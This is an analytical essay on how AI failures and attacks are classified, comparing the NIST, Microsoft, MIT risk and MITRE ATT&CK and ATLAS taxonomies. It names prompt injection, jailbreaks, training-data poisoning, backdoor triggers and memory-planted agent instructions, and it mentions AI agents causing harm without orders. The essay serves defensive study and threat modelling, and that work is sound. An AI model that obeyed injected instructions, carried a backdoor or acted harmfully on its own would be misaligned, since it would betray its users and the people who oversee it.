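Two failures can have the same effect but different mechanisms. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an argument that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic danger than one subtly altered by an attacker. A car may drive through the junction in both cases. The model misclassifies the altered sign, but when the sign has fallen there may be nothing to classify. A more robust image classifier wouldn't help then, and the car would need a map or a rule for approaching junctions.

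### What replaced the divide

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems, which can plan and act with some independence. The taxonomy no longer divides failures by intent. One axis separates security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society more widely. The other axis separates failures that are new with agents from those already known in other AI systems.

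The change fixes the classification of the email assistant case. Disclosing the price list breaches confidentiality whoever wrote the message, so the attacker's email and the supplier's request both lead to a security failure. The analyst can choose a category without knowing the sender's intentions.

The new axes also have weaknesses. Security and safety overlap, because an agent that deletes a hospital's records makes data unavailable and may also harm patients. The distinction between new and known failures depends on the date, since a failure that is new in one edition will be known by the next. Neither axis describes the failure mechanism or shows whether there was an attacker.

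*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) leaves out intent as well, but sorts its fifteen failure modes by where they arise. Reasoning failures arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct. Input and context failures arise in the material the model receives. System and operational failures arise after the model responds, when the application calls tools or applies business rules. This helps to decide which part of a product to examine. The leaked price list belongs in two categories, because the instruction arrived in the context and the mail tool carried it out, and listing it under only one would leave out a part that needs repair.

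### NIST's objectives and the methods beneath them

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks. It sorts them first by the attacker's objective, which it defines by the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate.

| Objective | What the attacker wants | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Other people can't get timely and reliable service | Energy-latency attack, in which certain queries cost the system unusual time or power |
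| Integrity | The system works against its purpose and gives outputs that suit the attacker | Evasion |
| Privacy | The system leaks restricted information about its data or about the model itself | Membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data |
| Misuse | The attacker gets round the limits that a developer has put on harmful uses | Prompt injection |

The first three objectives apply to both predictive and generative AI. Cisco, which employs two of the taxonomy's six authors, explains in a blog post that misuse is an additional category for generative AI. A general-purpose language model may have many dangerous abilities to unlock, whereas a mail-sorting classifier has few.

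These objectives resemble tactics but are broader. Stealing an employee's login and copying a price list are separate steps with different short-term goals, but both would count as privacy breaches in this sense. The objectives also leave out motive. The rival bidder wants money, but the taxonomy records only that confidential data leaked.

Compared with the 2010 taxonomy, the main addition for predictive systems is privacy. Vassilev and colleagues include model extraction there, so copying a classifier now has a category. Energy-latency attacks are another addition. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues thought it uncommon for attackers to disrupt a learning system without tampering with its training, and gave only hypothetical examples, such as flooding a spam filter with images that took a long time to process.

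An index lists numbered methods under each objective. Prompt injection appears under all four objectives for generative AI with the same number, 018, which shows that it is one method with several uses. Indirect injection can cause the leaks, false outputs and loss of service already described. The fourth objective is misuse, as when a user injects text to obtain material that the model's developer meant to withhold.

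Other methods have less consistent numbers. Model poisoning, in which the attacker takes control of the model's parameters, is numbered 011 under availability, 026 under integrity and 051 under supply chain attacks. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds training samples but can't choose their labels, is 012 under both availability and integrity. The first two digits normally indicate the objective, and 01 stands for availability. A program that counted attacks by those digits would count every prompt injection as an availability attack, even those that stole data. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index, so a later edition may differ.

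The index also mixes levels in other ways, so its entries can't all be compared as methods. "Supply chain attacks" has a heading beside the objectives, although a supply chain is a route into a system, not an objective. "Black-box evasion" is listed next to "evasion", although it is the form of evasion used by attackers with little knowledge of the model. "Misaligned outputs", listed under integrity, describes what the system produces.

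For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues do better in a diagram that links each objective to the capabilities an attacker needs. It lists six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the inputs in use, control of the source code, the ability to query the model, and limited control of the labels, which is strictly a restriction rather than a capability. An attacker who wants an integrity violation and controls only the inputs can attempt evasion. One who also controls training data can plant a backdoor, training the model to give wrong outputs whenever a chosen pattern appears. For example, a street-sign classifier with a backdoor might identify a stop sign correctly unless it has a particular sticker on it.

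The diagram shows defenders which attacks become impossible when the attacker loses a capability. If outsiders can't influence the training data, they can't poison it for any purpose. They may still be able to query the finished model, which is enough for some availability, integrity and privacy attacks. Defenders can use the attacker's objective to identify what is at risk and the required capability to identify where a control can work.

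*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) objects to the term "misuse" in Peter Neumann's 1994 list of computer risks because it implies a deliberate act and so misses accidental oversights. Neumann's list has a separate entry for inadvertent mistakes in using a system, which weakens the objection. The term does no harm in a taxonomy of attacks, but it would mislead in a record of accidents, where a user may obtain dangerous instructions from a chatbot without having asked for them.

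### Incidents with uncertain causes

To use any of these taxonomies, an analyst must know what happened, but outsiders often know only what a newspaper reported about a real incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed a scheme for such cases in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. They worked with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI.

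Their scheme is called Goals, Methods and Failures. "Goals" are what the AI system was for, such as translation or face recognition. "Methods" are the technologies it used, such as a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Neither term describes an attacker, which can mislead readers used to security catalogues. "Failures" are technical causes, such as a bias in the training data or a change in the world that made the data out of date. They correspond mostly to vulnerabilities and failure mechanisms.

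An annotator first identifies the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports. They then look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, because such systems often use similar technology. From these incidents and expert knowledge, they infer which methods the system probably used, and then use the goal and methods to identify likely causes of failure. For example, if a news story describes a serious mistranslation but not how the software worked, the annotator can confidently record "translation" as the goal, infer the kind of model from the date and the product, and then consider the known weaknesses of such models.

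The annotator also gives every label a confidence level, where "known" means nearly certain and "potential" means more likely than usual to apply. They link each label to passages in the reports and add comments explaining the choice, so others can check the reasoning or correct it when new facts appear.

In a trial on 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time, Pittaras and McGregor marked 48.68 per cent of the labels as known and 51.32 per cent as potential. These figures combine goals, methods and failure causes. Goals are much easier to establish, so the share of known causes may well be lower. Incidents had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. Annotators can give an incident more than one cause, so a count of causes will come to several times the number of incidents.

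Using past incidents as a guide can spread errors. If annotators wrongly attribute one translation failure to biased data, the next annotator will find that label and may repeat it. The confidence marks help only if people treat an earlier "potential" cause as a guess, and copying that guess to other incidents adds no evidence for it.

The larger problem has been getting people to fill in the fields. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed sources that security teams could use to track attacks on AI. They considered Goals, Methods and Failures well suited to short and incomplete reports, but found that most entries in the AI Incident Database had only basic details such as a title, a date and the parties involved. The database still offers fields for the known goal, technology and technical failure, but contributors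 don't have to use them, so the completed entries may not be typical of the rest.

### Entity, intent and timing

The MIT AI Risk Repository again sorts risks by intent, but as one of three axes. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted descriptions of risks from other people's taxonomies and sorted them by cause. The collection grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in its fourth version, of December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The paper on that version, which appeared in March 2026, gives the total as 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues could assign causes to 1,480 of the risks.

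| Axis | Question | Share of the risks with assigned causes |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Was the outcome expected in pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Does it happen before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18 per cent, is a human causing harm intentionally after deployment, followed by an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment, at 14 per cent. About 8 per cent of the risks are caused by an AI system and have an intentional outcome. Microsoft's 2019 division had no clear place for these risks because it linked intent to an adversary attacking the system from outside. The MIT taxonomy can include an AI agent that attacks without orders.

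Under this definition, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone wanted the harm. Avižienis and colleagues describe a manager who leaves out a safeguard to save money. That manager could fall into the same category as a saboteur if the manager expected the accidents that followed.

The 30 per cent under "other" also includes both risks with no stated intent and risks that can arise by accident or by design. One of Slattery and colleagues' examples of the second kind is that an AI system might infringe people's privacy through the data it collects. A defender would respond differently to a risk whose intent is unknown than to one that occurs both ways. Pittaras and McGregor avoid confusing the two by recording confidence separately from the category.

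These percentages show what people who write about AI risk have chosen to include, not how often harm happens, and a risk that appears in twenty documents can count twenty times. Only one team member coded each risk, consulting the others where necessary, and nobody outside the team has tested whether independent coders would agree.

Arcola AI has since built a language-model pipeline that applies the same taxonomy to the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, the pipeline tagged about half of the incidents as intentional. The repository's *Incident timeline* shows that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. People submit the reports voluntarily, so part of the increase may reflect changes in what they notice and think worth reporting.

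A separate count in the AI Incident Database lists 416 intentional incidents, 560 unintentional and 12 other. The intentional share is 42 per cent, somewhat below the other figure, but the count covers only 988 incidents, while Krawczyk and colleagues give a total of 1,366 for March 2026. The "other" category differs more, with about 1 per cent of these incidents compared with 30 per cent of the risks. This is probably because an incident report describes a particular event with identifiable people in it, whereas a general risk entry such as "loss of privacy" covers both accidents and attacks.

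The intentional share includes incidents in which nobody attacked an AI system, so it does not measure how common such attacks are. The systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos, and the largest group of incidents concerned malicious actors, mostly committing fraud or manipulating people. When a criminal uses a video generator to impersonate a company director, the generator works as its user intends, and the person deceived may never have used an AI system. Microsoft's 2019 category of intentional failures required an adversary who subverts the system itself. The MIT repository classifies such attacks separately, by type of harm, under the heading "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which again combines the weakness with the method of exploiting it.

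## How ATT&CK built its two levels, 2013 to 2020

MITRE built ATT&CK to find out how well its own defenders could detect an intruder. In 2010 it set up a research programme called the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX) to study attackers who had already got past a network's outer defences. Such attackers went undetected for a median of 146 days, according to a figure from the security firm Mandiant cited in MITRE's *Detecting the Adversary Post-Compromise with Threat Models and Behavioral Analytics* (2016).

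*Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes the "cyber games" that MITRE held on about 250 machines in its live corporate network. A red team imitated known attackers, while a blue team tried to detect the intrusion and work out how far it had spread. The blue team had to learn to tell an intruder's actions from the large amount of harmless activity that staff generated.

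The red and blue teams worked from the same list of attacker behaviour, which became ATT&CK. The red team used it to plan its moves, and the blue team used it to measure how many of those moves it could detect. MITRE made the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) tell this history in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design document, which they revised in March 2020.

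The 2017 report on the cyber games labels each step of an invented intrusion. An employee opens an infected email attachment, which installs a program that lets the attacker control the computer remotely. These are some of the later steps.

| What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a Windows service to keep access to the computer | Persistence | New Service |
| Gives the service a name that looks legitimate | Defense Evasion | Masquerading |
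| Looks up the accounts on the system | Discovery | Account Discovery |
| Captures stored login details | Credential Access | Credential Dumping |
| Copies files to another computer on the network | Lateral Movement | Remote File Copy |
| Gathers documents of interest in one place | Collection | Data Staged |
| Compresses the documents before sending them out | Exfiltration | Data Compressed |

The whole story has 28 labels, eight of them for Discovery. The infected email has none, because ATT&CK at that time covered only what attackers did after breaking in.

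### Between life cycles and lists of exploits

Security teams already had general models of how attacks unfold. MITRE's own life cycle had seven stages: recon, weaponize, deliver, exploit, control, execute and maintain. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, the best-known model of this kind, also consists of ordered phases. Strom and colleagues consider these models useful for understanding attackers' broad goals, but too general to connect individual actions with goals or with the data that would reveal those actions. For example, a defender couldn't work out from the "maintain" stage alone that they should look for new Windows services with plausible names.

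They put STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat, in the same group. The six are spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE is about as general as a life-cycle model, but its categories have no order, and designers apply them to each part of a system in turn. Most of the categories correspond to a security property that an attack violates, as tampering violates integrity, so STRIDE is more like NIST's list of objectives than the Kill Chain.

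Databases of exploits are at the other extreme, and often include working code for attacking one particular piece of software. They give little idea of when or why an attacker would use the code. Databases of malicious software have a similar gap, and they also miss attackers who use legitimate programs, such as the administration tools that come with Windows.

MITRE wanted something in between. ATT&CK breaks the stages "control", "execute" and "maintain" into narrower tactics, such as Persistence and Lateral Movement, and lists the actions that serve each one. It also drops the fixed order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an attacker's goals change during an operation and that some tactics may never occur. For instance, an intruder may return to Discovery after reaching each new computer.

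"Level" has two meanings in this design. Life-cycle stages, techniques and exploits are levels of generality, and even a stage as general as "deliver" is still a method. Tactics and techniques are separate levels because they are supposed to answer different questions.

MITRE maintained two other catalogues, which ATT&CK was not meant to replace. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, and CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) lists ways of exploiting them. MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* recommends CAPEC for training developers and modelling threats to applications, and ATT&CK for defending networks and hunting for intruders. SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command, shows how the three differ. The entry numbers come from Radical Notion's *CVE vs CWE vs CAPEC*.

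| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Where SQL injection belongs |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | A type of weakness | CWE-89, the weakness that lets the text run |
| CAPEC | A method of exploiting a weakness | CAPEC-66, the method of attack |
| ATT&CK | An action that serves a goal during an intrusion | No entry of its own; a case of Exploit Public-Facing Application, under Initial Access |

CWE comes closest to recording why a system fails. ATT&CK doesn't require its techniques to identify a weakness, and many of them exploit no software flaw. For example, ATT&CK includes running ipconfig, a command that displays a Windows computer's network settings, because intruders use it. Support staff also use it every day to solve connection problems, and Strom and colleagues warn that an alert every time someone ran it would be excessive. The command works as Microsoft intended, so a defender has no failure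 mechanism to repair and has to judge from the context whether an intruder ran it.

### Why, how and sometimes what

In the 2020 revision, a tactic is the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique is the "how". For example, an intruder who wants login details (the tactic Credential Access) might extract them from the operating system (the technique OS Credential Dumping). In the sub-technique LSASS Memory, the intruder extracts them from the memory of LSASS, a Windows process.

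The design document gives an example of a procedure in which the hacking group APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into the LSASS process and read login details from its memory. This one procedure involves PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory, which ATT&CK lists separately. Procedures therefore don't form a bottom layer in which each belongs to a single technique.

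Strom and colleagues also allow a technique to state "what" the attacker gains by an action. They mention this mainly for Discovery, where techniques are named after the information the attacker seeks. An intruder can find a computer's network settings with ipconfig or with a PowerShell command, and both count as System Network Configuration Discovery. The tactic is then to learn about the system, and the technique is a narrower aim, to learn about its network settings. Only the procedure describes the method.

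The same mixture occurs outside Discovery. The design document's naming rule is that a technique's name should focus on what makes the technique unique, meaning what the attacker achieves "at an intermediate level of abstraction". Some tactics are also partly means. Execution, for example, covers running the attacker's code, which is rarely an attacker's final goal, and the document describes it as a means that attackers often combine with Initial Access and Lateral Movement.

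Almost every goal in an attack is also a means to another goal. An intruder runs code to steal a password, steals the password to reach a file server, and reaches the server to copy documents. MITRE had to divide that chain somewhere. Its division is useful if it separates steps that defenders can observe and respond to, but it doesn't mark a natural boundary between goals and methods.

### One technique with several tactics

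Since one action can serve several goals, Strom and colleagues treat tactics as tags and allow a technique to have more than one. In Process Injection, an attacker runs code inside a program that is already running. This can hide the code from defenders looking for unfamiliar programs, and it can also give the code that program's permissions. The technique therefore has two tags, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation.

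The tags list the goals a technique can serve, but an analyst still has to decide which one applied in each case. In the invented intrusion of 2017, the attacker schedules tasks to run programs on other computers, and the label is Execution. The design document uses scheduled tasks as an example of Persistence, since a task can also restart an attacker's program every morning. An incident report that contains only the term "scheduled task" therefore doesn't identify the attacker's goal.

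A single action can also have several labels. When the attacker in that story captures login details with a PowerShell script, the report labels the action as Credential Dumping under Credential Access, Scripting under Defense Evasion, and PowerShell under Execution. Counting labels would therefore overstate the number of steps the attacker took.

MITRE has also handled multiple goals by splitting a technique instead of tagging it. Until April 2018, one technique, Exploitation of Vulnerability, covered attacks on software flaws. MITRE then divided it into six variations, each for a particular tactic, according to its *Updates* (2018). One is Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, whose name combines a method with a goal. Separate entries allow separate advice, which is useful because defenders may need to protect a public website differently from an employee's laptop. However, anyone counting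 how often intruders exploit software flaws must now add up six entries.

### What earns a separate entry

Strom and colleagues weigh six factors when they decide whether a behaviour is distinct enough to be a technique.

| Factor | What they consider |
|---|---|
| Objective | What the behaviour accomplishes |
| Actions | How someone performs it |
| Use | Which groups use it, and whether they use it differently |
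| Requirements | Which files, permissions or system functions it needs or affects |
| Detection | What defenders have to monitor to notice it |
| Mitigations | What defenders can do to prevent it |

Objective, actions and use describe the attacker, detection and mitigations describe the defender's work, and requirements concern both, because the files an attacker needs or changes are also evidence. Strom and colleagues also consider whether a new entry would help ATT&CK's users and whether defenders would think of the behaviour as separate. If attackers carry it out in much the same way as an existing technique and defenders stop it in the same way, it usually belongs in that technique's entry.

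In both of their worked examples, whether a method got its own entry depended partly on how defenders detect or prevent it. Attackers can write SQL injections in many ways, but defenders look for all of them in the same kinds of logs and prevent most of them with the same secure programming. That was one reason not to give SQL injection its own entry. Detecting Process Injection effectively requires live monitoring of running programs, while related methods that first save a file to disk give defenders other opportunities. This difference counted in favour of listing Process Injection separately.

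MITRE may also remove an entry because it does little to help defenders. In 2020, it dropped Commonly Used Port, in which an attacker communicates through the same network ports as everyone else. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) explains that the entry was redundant and also described most harmless network traffic. Attackers still used common ports, but knowing this hardly helped anyone find them. By contrast, MITRE dropped Shared Webroot because it lacked evidence that real attackers used this technique.

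These rules are sensible for a catalogue meant to connect attacks with defences, but they make the boundary of a technique depend partly on the tools defenders have. Better monitoring could justify splitting an entry even if attackers did nothing new. A defender who can detect 80 out of 100 techniques can't conclude that 80 per cent of attacks would be visible, partly because any technique may have procedures that nobody has seen yet. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist to complete.

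The evidence is also uneven. Strom and colleagues note that most incidents never become public and that fewer reports cover persistent attackers on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows. ATT&CK's editors can accept a technique from published research even if nobody knows whether real attackers use it, provided it seems useful enough for attackers to adopt. Inclusion therefore shows that the editors considered a technique credible and relevant, but not that it is common.

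### Deleting a file

An intruder could delete files with the same command either to avoid detection or to deprive the owner of the data. Strom and colleagues classify the first as File Deletion, a sub-technique of Indicator Removal on Host, under the tactic Defense Evasion. They classify the second as Data Destruction, under the tactic Impact.

The right response depends on why the intruder deleted the files. If the intruder was hiding evidence, investigators need to recover it and find out what else happened, but a company whose customer records were destroyed first needs its backups. Investigators can often infer the purpose from which files were deleted, since someone who deletes their own hacking tools is probably covering their tracks.

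An intruder's purpose isn't always clear. Wiping a whole server before leaving, for example, removes the evidence and stops the company from working. ATT&CK permits several techniques for one behaviour, so an analyst with evidence of both purposes can record both. Without evidence of either, the two entries fit poorly because each implies a purpose. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume a technique that a report doesn't state, unless the incident could not have happened in any other way. A careful analyst would then write "deleted files, purpose unknown" and leave the tactic blank.

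The current description of Impact complicates the rule further. MITRE notes that attackers may use Impact techniques to pursue their final goal or "to provide cover for a confidentiality breach". Destroying data to distract from a theft could seem to belong under Defense Evasion, since its further purpose is concealment, but it belongs under Impact because the attacker deliberately destroys the data.

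File deletion therefore differs from Process Injection, which keeps the same name whichever of its goals the attacker has. With deletion, the analyst must decide on the goal before choosing the technique, so the two levels are not independent: the goal partly determines the technique. Howard and Longstaff's "flood" had a similar problem in 1998, since its definition included the aim of overloading the target.

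Before 2020, File Deletion was a separate technique, and its name described only the act. That year's reorganisation put it under Indicator Removal on Host, whose name includes the purpose. This makes the intended meaning clearer, but it also makes the entry less purely a description of what happened.

### New tactics

The design document states that tactics change little because attackers' goals are unlikely to change. Even so, MITRE increased the number of tactics from nine to twelve in four years.

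| Release | Main change | Tactics | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | First public version | 9 | 96 |
| July 2016 | Collection added | 10 | 121 |
| April 2018 | Initial Access added | 11 | 219 |
| April 2019 | Impact added | 12 | 14 new ones under Impact, 7 elsewhere |
| July 2020 | Sub-techniques added | 12 | 156, with 272 sub-techniques |

MITRE had previously treated Collection as part of Exfiltration because it regarded stealing data as one action. If a rival bidder signed in with a stolen password, found the company's price list on a file server and sent it out, the 2015 scheme would place both finding and sending the list under Exfiltration. Since July 2016, when MITRE's *Updates* (2016) announced the new tactic, finding the list has counted as Collection. According to Strom and colleagues, MITRE made the change because the two steps may happen at different times and defenders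 can detect them in different places, such as the file server's records and the traffic leaving the network.

The new boundary between Collection and Exfiltration was somewhat inconsistent. In the 2017 example, gathering documents in one place counts as Collection, but compressing and encrypting them counts as Exfiltration. The attacker does all of this before anything leaves the network. In 2020, MITRE combined compression and encryption in a technique called Archive Collected Data.

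Impact filled a larger gap. The earlier tactics mostly described how someone gets into a network and steals information, so they had no good place for ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for payment, or for attacks that wipe disks. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) introduced 14 techniques under Impact, each labelled with the property it damages. Wiping a disk affects availability, while changing the balance of a bank account affects integrity. Theft of information stays under Collection and Exfiltration, so Impact covers less than its name suggests.

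These changes qualify the idea that goals are the stable part of a threat model. Intruders were already collecting files before 2016, so that change was in how MITRE described attacks rather than in how attackers behaved. Impact was partly a response to a real change, since Strom and colleagues cite the rise of targeted ransomware. MITRE kept changing the tactics after 2020, and in April 2026 it split Defense Evasion in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Anyone who compares counts of tactics from different years has to check which version the analysts used.

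### Sub-techniques and the single parent

As ATT&CK grew, its techniques came to vary widely in how general they were. Strom and colleagues acknowledged in the 2018 edition that the list combined three levels of abstraction. Credential Dumping covered many ways of extracting passwords on several operating systems, while Rundll32 was named after a single Windows program that attackers misuse to run their own code. In the ATT&CK matrix, which lists techniques in columns under their tactics, Credential Dumping occupied one cell and Rundll32 occupied two, because Rundll32 could serve either Execution or Defense Evasion.

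This made the matrix a poor measure of a company's defences. Detecting one misused program would fill two cells, while detecting every form of credential dumping, a far larger task, would fill only one. In *Remapping Red Canary with ATT&CK sub-techniques*, Donohue, Nickels and Graeber describe "major discrepancies in the scope" of techniques as a growing problem. Katie Nickels also co-wrote the design document.

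In 2020, MITRE added a third layer, the sub-technique. Rundll32 became a sub-technique of Signed Binary Proxy Execution, which covers the misuse of several trusted programs. OS Credential Dumping remained a technique and gained eight sub-techniques. The number of techniques fell from 266 to 156, so the chart looked simpler, but the 272 sub-techniques made the catalogue more detailed, with 428 entries in all.

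Each sub-technique has only one parent technique, although a technique can belong to several tactics. Strom and colleagues considered allowing a sub-technique to have several parents but decided that the relationships would become too complicated to maintain.

Process Injection is tagged with both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, but one of its sub-techniques, Process Hollowing (starting a legitimate program and replacing its code in memory), serves only Defense Evasion. Strom and colleagues therefore let a sub-technique have fewer tactics than its parent, whereas in a strict tree the child would normally inherit whatever is true of the parent. The parent's tags show what the family of methods can do, and an analyst who has identified a particular sub-technique should use its own tags.

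Giving each sub-technique a single parent also creates duplicates. Steganography, hiding data inside something innocent such as a picture, appears twice among the sub-techniques of 2020, once under Data Obfuscation, for attackers who disguise their communications, and once under Obfuscated Files or Information, for those who disguise files. The basic method is the same, but the purpose determines the parent. The security firm Tripwire had called sub-techniques a necessary first step and proposed that MITRE go on to build ATT&CK on the principles of an ontology, a formal model of the things in a field and the relations between them. Such a model could record steganography once and link it to both uses, though it would be harder to print as a chart.

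When a report of a real attack is specific enough, MITRE lists it as an example under the sub-technique alone, and otherwise under the parent technique. A search for examples of OS Credential Dumping that ignores its sub-techniques will therefore miss the cases with the best evidence. Some techniques, such as intercepting two-factor login codes, have no sub-techniques because they have no natural subdivisions.

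### Are ATT&CK's tactics really tactics?

In October 2020, the security author Richard Bejtlich (2020) criticised MITRE's vocabulary in a post on his blog, *MITRE ATT&CK Tactics Are Not Tactics*. The design document defines tactics as "short-term, tactical adversary goals during an attack". Bejtlich found it odd that the definition uses "tactical" to explain "tactics", but he objected mainly to the word "goals".

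Bejtlich had studied military theory at a US service academy, where tactics meant the use and arrangement of forces in battle. He quotes similar definitions from the US Defense Department's dictionary and two military writers. The word comes from a Greek term for order or arrangement. Civilians use it similarly. An ice hockey coach's tactics include particular ways of passing and attacking, and a small business's marketing tactics include advertising and trade shows. In all these examples, tactics are methods people use to pursue goals. Bejtlich suspected that MITRE had started from the established phrase "tactics, techniques and procedures" and needed something to list under "tactics".

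He is right about ordinary usage, and NIST's security definition supports him, because it treats a tactic as the most general description of an actor's behaviour. But not all practitioners used the word this way. In 2017 SpecterOps drew on the military meaning, yet it described techniques as what an attacker needs to "accomplish the desired Tactics", which makes tactics sound like goals. The circular wording does little harm, because MITRE explicitly introduces each tactic with what the adversary "is trying to" do, such as get into a network or maintain a foothold.

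Bejtlich accepted that the first eleven tactics on the list could be goals, but he thought Impact could not be and that MITRE had forced it into the structure. His objection is stronger against the name than against the category. The name suggests an effect, and "Disruption" might have been clearer, but MITRE describes Impact as an attempt to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data, which an attacker can want to do.

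Much of the dispute is about names, as a reader's comment that Bejtlich added to the post shows. The reader calls compromising a supply chain a tactic for gaining initial access, and compromising a software supply chain a specific technique. The July 2020 version of ATT&CK has the same three levels in the same order, but Initial Access is the tactic, Supply Chain Compromise the technique and Compromise Software Supply Chain the sub-technique. The reader therefore uses "tactic" and "technique" one level lower than MITRE does.

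Bejtlich conceded that the choice of word made little difference to ATT&CK's content. He cared about it because MITRE presents ATT&CK as a common language. An analyst trained on the military or NIST definition might enter "phishing" as a tactic, while a colleague following MITRE would enter "Initial Access". If their employer combined the two reports, the resulting table of tactics would include both a method and a goal.

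## ATLAS and the attempt to apply the two levels to AI, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020, three months after ATT&CK gained sub-techniques, MITRE started the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a similar catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It became ATLAS in June 2021, when MITRE launched a website for it. ATLAS keeps ATT&CK's distinction between why an attacker acts (the tactic) and how (the technique).

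### From 30 techniques to 101

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

In the first release, 14 of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE (2021). The other two, now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, were specific to AI. MITRE later dropped four of the imported tactics and then restored them. The creation dates in the July 2026 data file, published by MITRE (2026), suggest that Privilege Escalation and Credential Access returned in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. By then, companies were using AI agents that could act on other systems. Under Lateral Movement, MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

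The techniques changed more than the tactics. In October 2023 MITRE added its first entries for large language models (LLMs), including LLM Prompt Injection, LLM Jailbreak and LLM Data Leakage. It added 13 more techniques in March 2025. Several concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. In September 2025 MITRE worked with the security firm Zenity to add seven techniques and eight sub-techniques for agents, such as planting instructions in an agent's memory.

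Of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 file, 55 have a creation date in 2025 or 2026. A few of these are older entries that MITRE reorganised, so the figure slightly overstates how many methods were new. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes part of the growth to Secure AI, a project in which 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, helped to extend the catalogue. MITRE also moved to monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date.

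### Techniques and tactics as pairs

MITRE also changed the data format. Its *ATLAS Data* describes the older format, which kept tactics and techniques in lists inside the matrix. In a November 2024 copy held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a technique's tactic appears under the heading "kill_chain", as if tactics were the stages of an attack.

The 2026 format stores tactics and techniques as separate items and records how they relate. A technique "achieves" a tactic, a sub-technique "specializes" a technique, and the matrix "sequences" the tactics. This is close to the formal model Tripwire had proposed for ATT&CK.

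The first relation, *A* ⊆ *T* × *G*, pairs techniques from the set *T* with tactics from the set *G*. The pair (*t*, *g*) belongs to *A* if MITRE lists technique *t* as a way to achieve tactic *g*. With 101 techniques and 16 tactics, 1,616 pairs are possible. The July 2026 file contains 111 of them, excluding sub-techniques.

| Position | Tactic | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | 8 | Search Victim-Owned Websites |
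| 2 | Resource Development | 10 | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| 3 | Initial Access | 7 | Phishing |
| 4 | AI Model Access | 4 | Full AI Model Access |
| 5 | Execution | 6 | LLM Prompt Injection |
| 6 | Persistence | 9 | Training Data Poisoning |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | 4 | Escape to Host |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | 15 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| 9 | Credential Access | 7 | RAG Credential Harvesting |
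| 10 | Discovery | 9 | Discover AI Model Family |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | 3 | Use Alternate Authentication Material |
| 12 | Collection | 4 | Data from AI Services |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | 6 | Create Proxy AI Model |
| 14 | Command and Control | 4 | AI Agent |
| 15 | Exfiltration | 6 | LLM Data Leakage |
| 16 | Impact | 9 | Denial of AI Service |

The positions set the order of the columns on the website, but attackers needn't follow that order. For example, someone who uses a deepfake to get past a face-recognition login has to make the deepfake first. Making it is AI Attack Staging, in position 13, and getting past the login is Initial Access, in position 3.

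Only eight techniques belong to more than one tactic.

| Technique | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Valid Accounts | Initial Access, Privilege Escalation |
| Evade AI Model | Initial Access, Defense Evasion, Impact |
| Manipulate AI Model | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
| Phishing | Initial Access, Lateral Movement |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| LLM Jailbreak | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation |
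| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Persistence, Defense Evasion |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access, Persistence |

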